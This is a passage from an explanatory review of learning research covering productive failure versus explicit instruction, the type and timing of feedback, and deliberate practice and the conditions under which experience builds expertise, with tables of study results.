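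"Expertise" here means knowledge of the particular task, not professional mastery, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains. An experienced surgeon in a first statistics course is a novice, while a twelve-year-old who has solved fifty equations of one type may no longer need examples of that type.

### Light bulbs

Little of this evidence directly tests productive failure, because most of the unguided learners never got a full explanation at the end. *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2019) reports two experiments in which every learner got one. Children of about ten at an Australian school had to work out which of several light bulbs was the most efficient. One bulb might use 30 joules of electrical energy a second and give out 15 as light, while another might use 20 and give out 12.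 The second is more efficient because it turns 60 per cent of its energy into light instead of 50, but many children choose the first because it gives more light.

Ashman and his colleagues randomly divided the children into two groups. One spent 15 minutes on such problems while the other read about an unrelated topic. All the children then attended the same 25-minute lecture on the correct method and the common mistake, and then the groups swapped tasks. In the second experiment, the problems gave the energy lost as heat instead of the energy given off as light, so the children had to subtract first. They took the test six days later in the first experiment and one day later in the second.

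| Test | Maximum | Problems first | Lecture first | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (64 children), similar questions | 35 | 17.6 | 24.7 | 0.56 |
| Experiment 1, transfer questions | 28 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2 (71 children), similar questions | 48 | 21.4 | 31.1 | 0.57 |
| Experiment 2, transfer questions | 27 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 0.56 |

Only the difference of 0.47 fell just short of statistical significance. These experiments are stronger than the Singapore trial in one respect, because the children were randomly assigned to groups and both groups heard the same lecture together.

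However, the swap also changed who got to practise the method. Children who heard the lecture first then spent 15 minutes applying it, while those who had begun with the problems spent that time reading. In Singapore, both groups had practice problems after the lesson. The Australian lecture also dealt with a typical wrong answer without building on the children's own attempts, and Sinha and Kapur found no benefit from starting with a problem for children of that age. The experiments are good evidence against setting problems first and then lecturing without further practice, at least for ten-year-olds learning a calculation, but weaker evidence against productive failure as Kapur designs it.

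### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides agree that beginners need a full explanation, but disagree about whether it should come before or after students try to solve problems. Kapur has objected that the usual evidence for explicit teaching comes from comparing it with problem solving that is not followed by an explanation. Kirschner and colleagues quote Cindy Hmelo-Silver, a supporter of problem-based learning, who suggested that a lecture may help while students are grappling with a problem.

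Sweller's side proposes to settle this with element interactivity, the number of things a learner must hold in mind together because each depends on the others. In an example from Ashman and colleagues about organisms in a forest, a child can learn the names "slug", "thrush" and "hawk" one at a time, but has to consider all three at once, along with which eats which, to work out what happens to the hawks when the slugs decline. In *When instructional guidance is needed* (2016), Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller used this idea to explain why people sometimes learn more by producing an answer and sometimes by studying one. Producing an answer should help when few elements interact, and studying a worked example should help when many do.

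The light-bulb experiments give this proposal less support than they seem to. By Ashman and colleagues' count, the first set of problems had eight interacting elements and the second had twelve. Yet the advantage of hearing the lecture first was almost the same on similar questions, at 0.56 and 0.57, and only slightly larger on transfer. Ashman and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment included an easy version, where the proposal predicts that starting with problems would work better.

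The standard deviation is also a problem for the proposal. Students have to find an average, subtract it from each score, square the results, add them, divide, take the square root and then compare players, which is about as many steps as in the bulb problem. Ashman and colleagues suggest that questions about concepts involve fewer interacting elements than questions about procedure, which would explain why productive failure helps with conceptual questions. But the number of interacting elements also depends on what the learner already knows, so unless researchers set it before an experiment, they can adjust it afterwards to fit any result.

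Whether learners should struggle before they are taught might depend instead on how much they already know. He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025) tested this in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners’ Prior Knowledge?*, using the same materials in two university courses. The students had to predict how changing part of a protein would affect the weak attractions between its parts, and they learned the theory from videos. On a test of basic knowledge, the median score was 12 out of 22 in the introductory biology course and 16 in the more advanced biochemistry course.

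Among the 367 biology students, those who tried a problem first did better on new problems of the same type than those who watched the videos first, scoring 6.3 marks out of 24 against 5.1. Among the 138 biochemistry students, those who watched the videos first did better, scoring 10.7 against 9.5. These gaps are only about 0.3 and 0.25 standard deviations.

The students who knew less gained from struggling first, which is the opposite of what cognitive load theory would suggest at first sight. The pattern doesn't fit productive failure either, because then both groups should have gained. He and colleagues point out that even the biochemistry students scored poorly and may still have been novices at this kind of problem. If so, their results would fit cognitive load theory, but the biology students' results still would not. He and colleagues also suggest that the biochemistry students thought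 they knew the material, answered from rules of thumb and never noticed what they were missing. This is speculation, but it would explain why the biochemistry students who tried the problem first also did worse on the quizzes in the videos, whereas the biology students who did so did better.

He and colleagues report no significant difference on less familiar problems in either course. But the test statistic they print for the biochemistry students (F = 4.14) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, not the 0.44 printed beside it, so instruction first may have given those students a small advantage on these problems too.

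Other studies of prior knowledge are just as divided. He and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and Sweller, with only 47 participants, in which physics beginners did better with instruction first and more advanced pupils did better with investigation first. They also cite a trial in a large biology course in which starting with problems helped students at every level and helped the weakest most.

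The type of outcome is a better guide. Sinha and Kapur found that struggling first improved conceptual knowledge and transfer but not procedural knowledge, and Kapur and Roll themselves do not recommend productive failure for teaching fluent calculation. A teacher who wants a class to calculate efficiencies correctly next week has little reason to begin with failure. But a teacher who wants secondary-school students to understand why a formula takes its form may gain by starting with a well-designed problem, provided there is time to teach the method and practise it afterwards. This rule has exceptions, such as a college chemistry experiment, cited by He and colleagues, in which the order of problem-solving and teaching made no difference to conceptual knowledge.

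None of these results supports leaving learners to fail on their own. The Singapore students produced about six formulas per group, all of them wrong, and without the lesson they would not have learned the correct one. Kapur and Roll say that the attempts are effective when direct instruction follows.

The poor results for general skills suggest a further limit. Sinha and Kapur cite Catherine Chase and David Klahr, who think problems of this kind give students too little indication of what to aim for. Suppose a pupil is learning to run fair experiments by rolling balls down a ramp. The pupil makes the ramp steeper and smoother at the same time, and the ball rolls further. That would be a success if the aim were distance, but the experiment has failed because it can't show which change made the difference. The pupil can't tell this from watching the ball or the ramp.

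## How does feedback correct errors, and how soon should it come?

The pupil who made the ramp steeper and smoother at the same time needs to be told that the result doesn't show the effect of each change separately. Whether a teacher or a computer program gives this feedback, someone has to decide what it should include and when it should come.

### One faulty line

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x + 4) = 21 and writes 3x + 4 = 21 as the next line. A teacher who spots the mistake could write any of four things beside it:

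| Content | What the teacher writes | What the student still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "This line is wrong." | Where the mistake is and how to fix it |
| Correct answer | "It should be 3x + 12 = 21." | Why the 4 became 12 |
| Reason | "The 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, including the 4." | The corrected line |
| Next step | "Solve your equation, then put your x back into the original one." | What the check reveals, and how to fix it |

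A student who follows the last instruction finds x = 17/3, puts it back into the original equation and gets 29 instead of 21. The student can later use the same check on other equations without a teacher.

How much a learner gains from hearing only "right" or "wrong" depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. On a true-or-false question, "wrong" reveals the answer, but on a question with six options it leaves five. The blindfolded adults in Thorndike's line-drawing experiment could improve with only this feedback because a line can only be too long or too short, and they had thousands of attempts to find out which.

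Most schoolwork offers more ways to be wrong and fewer attempts. The Hechinger Report describes a meta-analysis of computerised feedback, led by Van der Kleij, in which simply marking answers wrong was the least effective form of feedback. Some students who received it did worse later than students who had received no feedback on the same questions. They tended to click through other answers without thinking until the computer accepted one.

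Guessing again does no harm if the learner eventually studies the right answer. In *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning* (Butler, Karpicke and Roediger, 2007), some students kept choosing answers to six-option questions until they were right, while others were just shown the answer. Everyone saw each question with its correct answer for ten seconds. A week later, the two groups remembered 64 and 65 per cent of the facts.

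Those questions asked for facts that need little explanation, such as the state where the reformer Dorothea Dix was born. Explanations matter more for concepts. In *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, 300 students at Iowa State University learned complex concepts, and those who received explanations did better on later classification questions than those who saw only the correct answers.

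### When feedback lowers performance

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, gathered 607 effect sizes from studies with 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by d = 0.41 on average, but it made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons. Neither sampling error nor the difference between good and bad news could explain these negative effects. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists had assumed that feedback helps, as Thorndike's law of effect implied, since praise should strengthen good responses and criticism should weaken bad ones.

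Kluger and DeNisi's explanation assumes that people compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap between them. Attention is limited, so people work only on the gaps they attend to, and feedback can move their attention from one gap to another. Kluger and DeNisi distinguish three levels of attention: the details of the task, the motivation to do it, and the self. They propose that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves away from the task and towards the self.

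Feedback such as "the 3 multiplies the 4 too" sends a student back to the bracket, while "you are in the bottom quarter of the class" makes them think about the gap between the person they hoped to be and the one the mark describes. They can close that gap by correcting the algebra or by deciding that mathematics doesn't matter. According to Kluger and DeNisi's shorter 1998 paper, *Feedback Interventions*, thinking about oneself also uses up mental resources that the task needs and stirs up feelings that interfere with it.

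The theory predicts that praise can be as distracting as an insult. In the 1996 data, feedback that contained praise or destructive criticism had weaker effects than feedback without them. Feedback worked better when people also had a goal for the task, perhaps because the goal kept their attention on it. Thorndike had noticed in 1913 that school grades can impede learning, and blamed their lack of detail and the comparison with other pupils.

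This support comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways, and Kluger and DeNisi admit they have no good theory of which tasks benefit most. They also concentrate on motivation and leave learning out of their shorter account. Performance and learning can move in opposite directions, as they did in Shea and Morgan's experiment, so the one-third figure doesn't show how often feedback leaves people with less skill.

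Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped more on simple or familiar tasks, so beginners, who probably needed it most, gained least. But *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?* cites work by Fyfe and colleagues in which learners who knew little about a type of problem improved more at the procedure when they got feedback while exploring it. Learners who knew more did better without feedback. The kind of feedback may explain the disagreement. Kluger and DeNisi's examples include grades and job appraisals, which encourage people to think about themselves, while a beginner stuck on a procedure needs to know which step went wrong.

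### How much explanation is worth giving

In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) pooled 994 effects from 435 studies of students and teachers, including some that Kluger and DeNisi had used. The average effect was d = 0.55, and 17 per cent of effects were negative. After they removed 35 extreme values, the average fell to 0.48. One of the studies behind those values supposedly had an effect of 11.98, which they could not reproduce from the original paper.

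They then sorted the effects by the information that the feedback contained:

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective, typically a verdict with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 |

The order is plausible, but 0.99 probably overestimates what a teacher would gain by writing fuller comments. It comes from only 42 effects, which still varied widely, and Wisniewski and colleagues classified the feedback from the papers' abstracts. Their high-information category also includes help with managing attention or motivation, as well as explanations of errors. Across the whole collection, effects were smaller in studies with a control group than in those that only tested students before and after (0.42 against 0.63), and smaller in dissertations than in journal articles (0.36 against 0.49).

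Experiments that vary only whether feedback includes an explanation find smaller benefits. In the 1980s John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the LISP tutor, a program that checked students' code as they wrote it in the programming language LISP and responded to each error. In one comparison, some students got an explanation of each error while others were told only that they had made one. During practice, the students who got explanations made mistakes on 15 per cent of steps, compared with 22 per cent for the others, and fixed 65 per cent of their mistakes on the first try, compared with 38 per cent. On the final exam, however, they scored 76 per cent and the others 80, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

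A similar program for geometry at first gave the same result. The researcher, McKendree, then rewrote the messages to fit the specific problems more closely, and in a second experiment students who received them also did better at the end. The LISP students, by contrast, did enough exercises to reach a high standard with or without explanations, so explanations only got them there faster. The geometry students did a fixed number of problems, and without good explanations some finished still holding their misunderstandings. Explanations therefore seem to matter most to learners who won't get many more attempts.

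Learners may not be good judges of what helps them. *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2025) compared compiler error messages, automated test results, and AI-written comments as feedback for over 200 students at two universities. The students rated the test results as most helpful, but they performed significantly better with the AI comments. This result applies to problems they solved while they had the feedback, and doesn't show what they could later do alone.

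### Four versions of the LISP tutor

Albert Corbett and Anderson used the LISP tutor to study timing. They kept the exercises the same and changed what happened after an error. In a 1991 experiment that ran over five lessons, the average test scores were as follows:

| Version | What the program did after an error | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Required the student to correct it at once | 55% |
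| Flagged | Put the faulty code in bold and let the student decide when to fix it | 55% |
| On demand | Nothing until the student asked | 58% |
| No feedback | Nothing, though students could ask whether a solution was correct | 43% |

The three groups with feedback scored about the same, but immediate feedback saved the most time. Students without step-by-step feedback took about three times as long over the exercises as those with immediate feedback, and failed to solve a quarter of them. The other groups had to reach a working solution every time. The group without feedback scored lower, at 43 per cent, but this may reflect the unsolved exercises more than the missing feedback. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) describes the same pattern, with immediate feedback fastest and the three tutored groups scoring about the same on tests.

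An earlier experiment shows that the extra help is unnecessary on easy problems. *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program* (Corbett and Anderson, 1990) tested the four versions on 55 students, but only for the first two lessons, where most people could eventually solve the exercises on their own. It found no reliable differences in time or test scores, even for the students without a tutor. Those students could still run their code to see whether it worked, and this slow but dependable check was enough. On harder problems, students could see that their code failed without being able to work out why.

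The same students rated how hard the exercises were and how well they had learned the material. Those without a tutor found the exercises easiest (2.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 with immediate feedback) and thought they had learned the most. But their ratings of their own learning correlated only weakly with their test scores (r = 0.24, against 0.52 with immediate feedback). The groups were small, but the result suggests that frequent correction can lead people to rate their learning lower and judge it more accurately.

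Leaving students to ask for help did not work especially well. Only three of the eleven students with the on-demand version ever asked the program to check their code. Students who saw their errors in bold usually fixed them straight away, although they were free to carry on.

### Feedback a day later

In the LISP experiments, delay meant minutes within one exercise. Other researchers have compared feedback straight after a question with feedback hours or days later. Kulik and Kulik reviewed 53 studies of timing in 1988 and found that immediate feedback usually worked better in classrooms with real quizzes and course material, but delayed feedback usually worked better in controlled experiments where people learned the content of a test. In *Learning from Feedback*, Smith and Kimball (2010) note that delayed feedback worked better in seven of eight studies in that review, and that later correction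 has helped in experiments with delays from 15 seconds to four days.

Butler and his co-authors ran two such experiments. Undergraduates read short passages, took a multiple-choice test and later had to recall the answers without any options to choose from. Some facts did not appear on the first test at all, and some appeared without feedback. The table shows what share of the facts students recalled at the end:

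| | 48 students, final test next day | 40 students, final test a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the first test | 31% | 26% |
| Tested, no feedback | 51% | 42% |
| Tested, immediate feedback | 68% | 60% |
| Tested, delayed feedback | 73% (after 10 minutes) | 70% (after a day) |

The five-point advantage of a ten-minute delay could easily be due to chance, but the ten-point advantage of a day's delay was statistically significant. In the second experiment, feedback of either kind added an average of 23 points compared with testing without feedback, so getting feedback mattered more than when it came.

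Butler and colleagues offer two reasons why delayed feedback helps. After a correct answer, it works like spaced practice because the learner sees the fact again after a gap. After a wrong answer, the memory of the mistake fades during the delay, so it competes less with the correction.

Delayed feedback may also have helped because students had seen it more recently. The final test came a week after the first one, so they had seen the delayed feedback six days earlier and the immediate feedback seven days earlier. Lu, Sales and Heffernan (2021), in *Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback on Learning*, argue that many apparent benefits of delay may come from this shorter gap. But the gap can't explain all of them, because in *Delayed versus immediate feedback in children’s and adults’ vocabulary learning* (2009), delayed feedback still did better for at least some of the learners when the researchers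 kept the gap equal.

Immediate feedback may work better in classrooms because students ignore feedback that comes late. Butler's laboratory participants had to look at every correct answer for ten seconds, whereas a student who gets an essay back after two weeks may look only at the mark. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* gives the same explanation and suggests that delayed feedback might suit doctors, who have more reason to read it, although researchers still need to test this.

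If inattention is the problem, teachers can make students read the comments. The Learning Scientists describe two classroom experiments by Mullet and colleagues on homework feedback. In the first, delayed feedback led to better exam results than immediate feedback. In the second, some students also had to review the feedback to earn course credit. The "immediate" feedback became available only after the homework deadline, so a student who had finished early might have waited days for it. A programming teacher can't learn from such an experiment whether to interrupt a student who is in the middle of writing a function.

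How soon feedback should come probably also depends on the structure of the task. In a test on Dorothea Dix and other facts, one wrong answer doesn't affect the next question, so correction can wait a day with little harm. A mistake in the second line of an algebra problem spoils every line below it, and the student may spend twenty minutes practising the wrong problem. Conversation in a foreign language is closer to algebra, since people build on what they have just said. *Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning*, a systematic review, found immediate correction at least as effective as delayed correction in that setting.

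### Can there be too much feedback?

How often feedback comes may have effects separate from how quickly it comes. According to the guidance hypothesis, which comes from research on learning movements, feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but harms later learning. For example, a tennis player can judge a serve by the feel of the racket and where the ball lands. If a coach announces every error, the player can come to rely on the announcements, neglect this other information, and then have trouble detecting errors once the coach has gone.

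Schmidt and Shapiro (1986), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, described six experiments that suggested this sort of over-reliance. Their concern was skills like marksmanship, which soldiers eventually have to perform without an instructor. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, drew on experiments with both movements and words to warn more generally against judging training by how fast people improve during it.

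The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt published in 1990. People who got feedback on only half of their attempts, mostly the early ones, later remembered a movement better than people who got it every time. But even this paper gives mixed support, since Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list its first experiment among several studies in which feedback after every attempt did not harm learning.

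Later results conflict on how often feedback should come. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, four groups practised a balancing task with feedback on none, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of their attempts, and only the 67 per cent group improved. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned a new way to coordinate the joints of an arm, using sounds as feedback. Those who heard the sounds on every attempt retained the movement better than those who heard them on half. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, also favour frequent feedback for slalom movements on a ski simulator. Perhaps beginners need frequent feedback on a complicated movement because they can't yet interpret what they feel.

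The hypothesis also predicts that people who practised with less feedback will compare better with those who had more on a test a day later than on one straight after practice, because the benefit of relying on frequent feedback will have faded by then. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* looked for this shift across the published experiments, following a preregistered plan, and found no significant shift. This doesn't rule out a small one, but it leaves little reason to withhold a fixed share of feedback from every learner.

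Programming courses provide clearer examples of feedback as a crutch, although these come more from teachers' observations than from controlled experiments. Many courses use autograders, which test a student's code and return a mark within seconds. In *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects*, Leinonen, Denny and Whalley (2022) cite a warning by Baniassad and colleagues that students change something, resubmit and use the result to decide what to do next, until they are "learning the grader, not learning the concepts". Baniassad's team deducted marks when a new submission scored lower than an earlier one. This made some students anxious, but it also led them to test their own code before submitting it. In the course that Leinonen and colleagues describe, the first two submissions of each task were free, and each further one added a 10 per cent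 penalty, up to a limit of 70 per cent.

### What "rapid" should mean

People who recommend rapid feedback may mean that corrections should come soon after an attempt, that they should be frequent, or that help should be available before the learner has tried anything. These are separate choices. An examiner who marks every answer but returns the exam a week later gives frequent but slow feedback. A driving instructor who comments immediately, but only at every fifth junction, gives fast but infrequent feedback. A program that displays the first line of the solution while the student is still reading the question isn't giving feedback, because the student hasn't attempted anything yet.

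The LISP results support a short delay before feedback on problems with many steps, but they don't support giving help before students try. Even the strictest version of the tutor interrupted only after students had typed something, although they could ask for a hint. Students still had to produce each piece of code, and fast feedback only reduced the time they spent dealing with the consequences of a mistake.

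For this reason, struggle and fast correction can be combined. The student with 3(x + 4) = 21 first writes a complete solution and then substitutes the answer into the original equation. Getting 29 instead of 21 shows that something is wrong, and the student has a few minutes to look for the mistake. The teacher points to the bracket only after that, and explains it if necessary. The delay is short, but the student has had to choose a method, carry it out and judge the result. If the teacher had written 3x + 12 = 21 at the start, the student would have practised only the subtraction and the division. Good human tutors seem to work in a similar way. Merrill, Reiser and colleagues (1994), in *Tutoring*, recorded tutors teaching LISP and found that they responded to mistakes and actively guided the work, but took care to leave part of it to the student.

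Clear evidence supports committing to an answer first when the learner can make a sensible attempt, as with the word pairs that people remembered better after guessing wrongly. But in the Iowa State experiment, students who had to classify examples themselves did no better on the classification questions than students who only observed. The Australian children who tried the light-bulb problems before the lecture did worse than those who heard it first.

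The remaining choice is how long to let the learner work alone. In the 1990 experiment, students without a tutor had to try at least five times before they could move on with faulty code, and if they gave up, the program showed them a correct solution. Such a limit is easy to set for short exercises, but the right number of attempts depends on whether the student is trying different things. A student who has tried three ways of expanding the bracket is still learning about it, while one who has submitted the same line three times needs to be told now why it is wrong.

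## Why does experience produce experts in some fields and not in others?

A student with a good tutor may correct hundreds of mistakes in a term. Few professionals have their work checked that closely, but they have decades to learn from it. Some become far better than beginners, while others become more confident but not much more skilled. One explanation is that they practise differently. Another is that some kinds of work offer much less to learn from, however hard people try.

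### Deliberate practice

In 1993 the psychologists Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised in each year of their lives. By the age of 20, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of solitary practice, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The psychologists called this deliberate practice, meaning exercises that a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons.

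Ericsson and Harwell (2019) list four requirements for deliberate practice in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. A qualified teacher must work with the student individually and choose something the student can improve before the next lesson. The student must be able to keep the goal in mind, such as how a passage of music should sound. The exercise must give immediate feedback on each attempt. The student must also be able to try again with changes until the result comes close to the goal.

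A violinist practising alone gets this feedback by listening, but only if they can hear their mistakes. Ericsson and Harwell describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine who played through their pieces a few times, did not notice their errors and hardly improved.

Ericsson later added two terms for activities that fall short of deliberate practice. Purposeful practice is working alone towards a specific improvement without a teacher's guidance, as when a chess player studies positions from books. Naive practice is simply doing the activity. A lawyer who spends all year drafting whatever contracts clients need is doing naive practice, even if the work is demanding.

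The violinists' hours also inspired the popular rule that anyone needs 10,000 hours to become an expert. Ericsson rejected the rule and estimated that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000. The number also varies between people. In a study of a Buenos Aires chess club by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, players reported taking from about 3,000 to 23,600 hours to reach master level.

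### How much do hours of practice explain?

Ericsson and his colleagues claimed in 1993 that differences in practice largely account for differences in how well people perform. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested this claim on 88 studies with 11,135 participants. It defined deliberate practice more broadly than Ericsson and his colleagues had, as structured activity that people do to improve.

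Their measure was the correlation, r, between people's accumulated hours and their performance. The square of r is the share of the variance in performance that hours explain. For games such as chess, r was 0.51, and 0.51² is 0.26. Roughly speaking, if all the players had practised for the same number of hours, the variance in their results would have been about a quarter smaller. In 2018 the three researchers published a corrigendum to their paper, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the corrected figures:

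| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

Practice could still be useful in the professions despite this figure. As Hambrick and colleagues point out, these correlations compare people with one another and don't measure anyone's progress. Suppose three programmers all improve steadily with practice, but take 500, 1,500 and 3,000 hours to reach the same level. Their hours of practice wouldn't predict which of them is best, even though practice improved all three.

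Ericsson (2016) objected to a similar analysis of sports by the same team because it counted hours spent on almost any activity connected with a sport, including competitions, play and watching games on television. Adding these hours together can hide which activities matter. In one of the studies, international athletes had spent eight times as many hours with an individual coach as state-level athletes had, but the state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as long watching their sport on television.

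Ericsson and Harwell therefore reanalysed the 2014 collection. They kept a result only if it measured reliably superior performance, the practice was meant to improve that performance, and people had practised alone or under individual supervision. This left 14 of the 157 results. The average correlation between practice and performance was 0.54, so practice explained 29 per cent of the variance in performance.

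They then allowed for errors in the measurements, since people misremember their hours and a tournament result depends partly on luck. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error:

corrected r = 0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78

Squaring 0.78 gives 61 per cent, which would support the original claim. However, the result depends heavily on the reliability of 0.6 that Ericsson and Harwell assumed for remembered hours. Ericsson had earlier estimated that reliability at 0.7 to 0.8. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, practice explains 46 per cent.

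Hambrick and colleagues also accuse Ericsson of changing his definition of deliberate practice when results were unfavourable. In 2014 he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including studies of chess and darts that he had cited as support for his theory. They add that in his own reanalysis, practice guided by a teacher, which he called the gold standard, predicted performance only slightly better than self-directed practice (r = 0.56 against 0.51). But *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* supports his complaint about mixing different activities, and argues that many of the results came from practice that nobody had tailored to the individual.

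Neither side has good evidence about the professions. No study of the professions met Ericsson and Harwell's requirements, so their higher figures apply only to games, music, sports and one spelling competition.

### Did anyone measure professional skill?

The 2014 figure for the professions came from seven correlations and 321 programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. The average correlation was 0.05, with a p-value of 0.62. These numbers imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.25, so practice could have explained up to about 6 per cent of the variance. The small sample alone therefore does not explain the gap between the professions and chess.

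Random error in the measurements does not explain the weak correlation either. If both reliabilities were as low as 0.5, correcting for them would raise the correlation only from 0.05 to 0.10. The studies may also have measured the wrong things, which is a more serious problem because no correction for random error can fix it. Three of the seven correlations came from referees, and the researchers who studied them remarked that most of their practice was irrelevant to making accurate calls. We would expect such practice to correlate only weakly with correct decisions.

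Performance in the professions is also hard to measure. A chess rating sums up many games against opponents of known strength, but an insurance seller's sales may depend on the district as much as on skill, and a programmer who takes the hardest tasks may finish the fewest. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about what well-designed practice could do for professionals. It mostly shows that the hours researchers have counted do not predict performance as they have measured it.

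Measurement may be only part of the explanation. Macnamara and colleagues also sorted all their results by how predictable the task was, which depends on how much the situation can change while someone plans and acts, and on how many actions are possible. Practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. The activities differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that practice helps less where situations rarely repeat.

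### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often professional judgement fails, while Gary Klein studied experts whose quick decisions were very good. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein treat intuition as recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of earlier cases, and the answer comes from memory. This can work only under two conditions. The environment must be valid, meaning that visible cues reliably predict the outcomes that matter. People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

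Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, because infected babies show real signs and the nurses see enough sick babies to learn them. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests were positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and uncovered a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

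Predicting share prices fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed its price up. Traders see clear results every day but can learn almost nothing from them. Kahneman and Klein reach a similar conclusion about long-term political forecasts, because the experts Philip Tetlock studied did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

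A valid environment can still involve a lot of chance. A poker player who makes the right bet may lose the hand, but good bets win more often over many hands, and players can learn to recognise them.

People in the same profession can work under these conditions in some tasks and not in others. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which research had found expertise, including livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and others in which experienced people did poorly, including stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that a financial analyst can become good at estimating what a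 company is worth, even though changes in its share price are almost impossible to predict.

Some environments contain cues that are real but too weak for people to learn from experience. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the humans in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong too, but they could detect weak cues across many cases and apply them the same way every time. People tend to miss such cues or use them inconsistently.

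### When past cases differ from present ones

Even a valid environment can teach the wrong lesson if the cases people learn from differ from the ones they have to judge. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, use this mismatch to define a wicked environment. They compare the setting where someone learns with the setting where they apply the lesson, and illustrate six possibilities with a manager who chooses job applicants, usually by their test scores:

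| How the two settings compare | What happens in hiring | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts job performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from chance | The test predicts performance, with some errors | Kind |
| Past cases are missing | The manager never sees how low scorers would have done | Wicked |
| Present cases cover a narrower range | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
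| They overlap only in part | New staff get excellent mentors, so they do better than they otherwise would | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by looks, which have no connection with performance | Wicked |

The missing cases are especially easy to overlook. Suppose 100 people apply, the manager hires the 20 who seem most promising in interviews, and 16 of them do well. Nobody can tell from those 20 whether the interviews helped, even though a success rate of 80 per cent looks like good judgement. If 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, their success rate would have been 80 per cent too, and choosing at random would have worked as well as the interviews.

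More experience doesn't solve the problem, because even after hiring 1,000 people, the manager knows nothing about the applicants who went elsewhere. But in the kind environment where the test predicts performance imperfectly, good and bad luck tend to even out as cases accumulate. That may take a great many cases, and Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that prediction can be harder in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones.

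People can also create the results that mislead them. Hogarth and colleagues retell a story about a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for predicting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. He was always right because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself. Every success must have made him more confident in the method.

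### Forecasters, doctors and therapists

One way to test experts' judgement is to check whether they are as accurate as they think. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains 90 per cent of the times they forecast a 90 per cent chance of rain. Larrick and Feiler report that American forecasters met this standard in a 1977 study. When people in general say they are 90 per cent sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time.

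Weather forecasters have reliable cues, such as changes in air pressure, and they find out within a day whether it rained. They repeat this process for years. But they are less successful at predicting hail than ordinary rain and temperature.

Doctors often work with valid cues but get worse feedback. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. An emergency doctor may never learn how a patient fared, because another ward or the patient's own doctor takes over. Larrick and Feiler add that the patients who come back are not a typical sample, and that later news is hard to interpret because other treatments may have affected the result.

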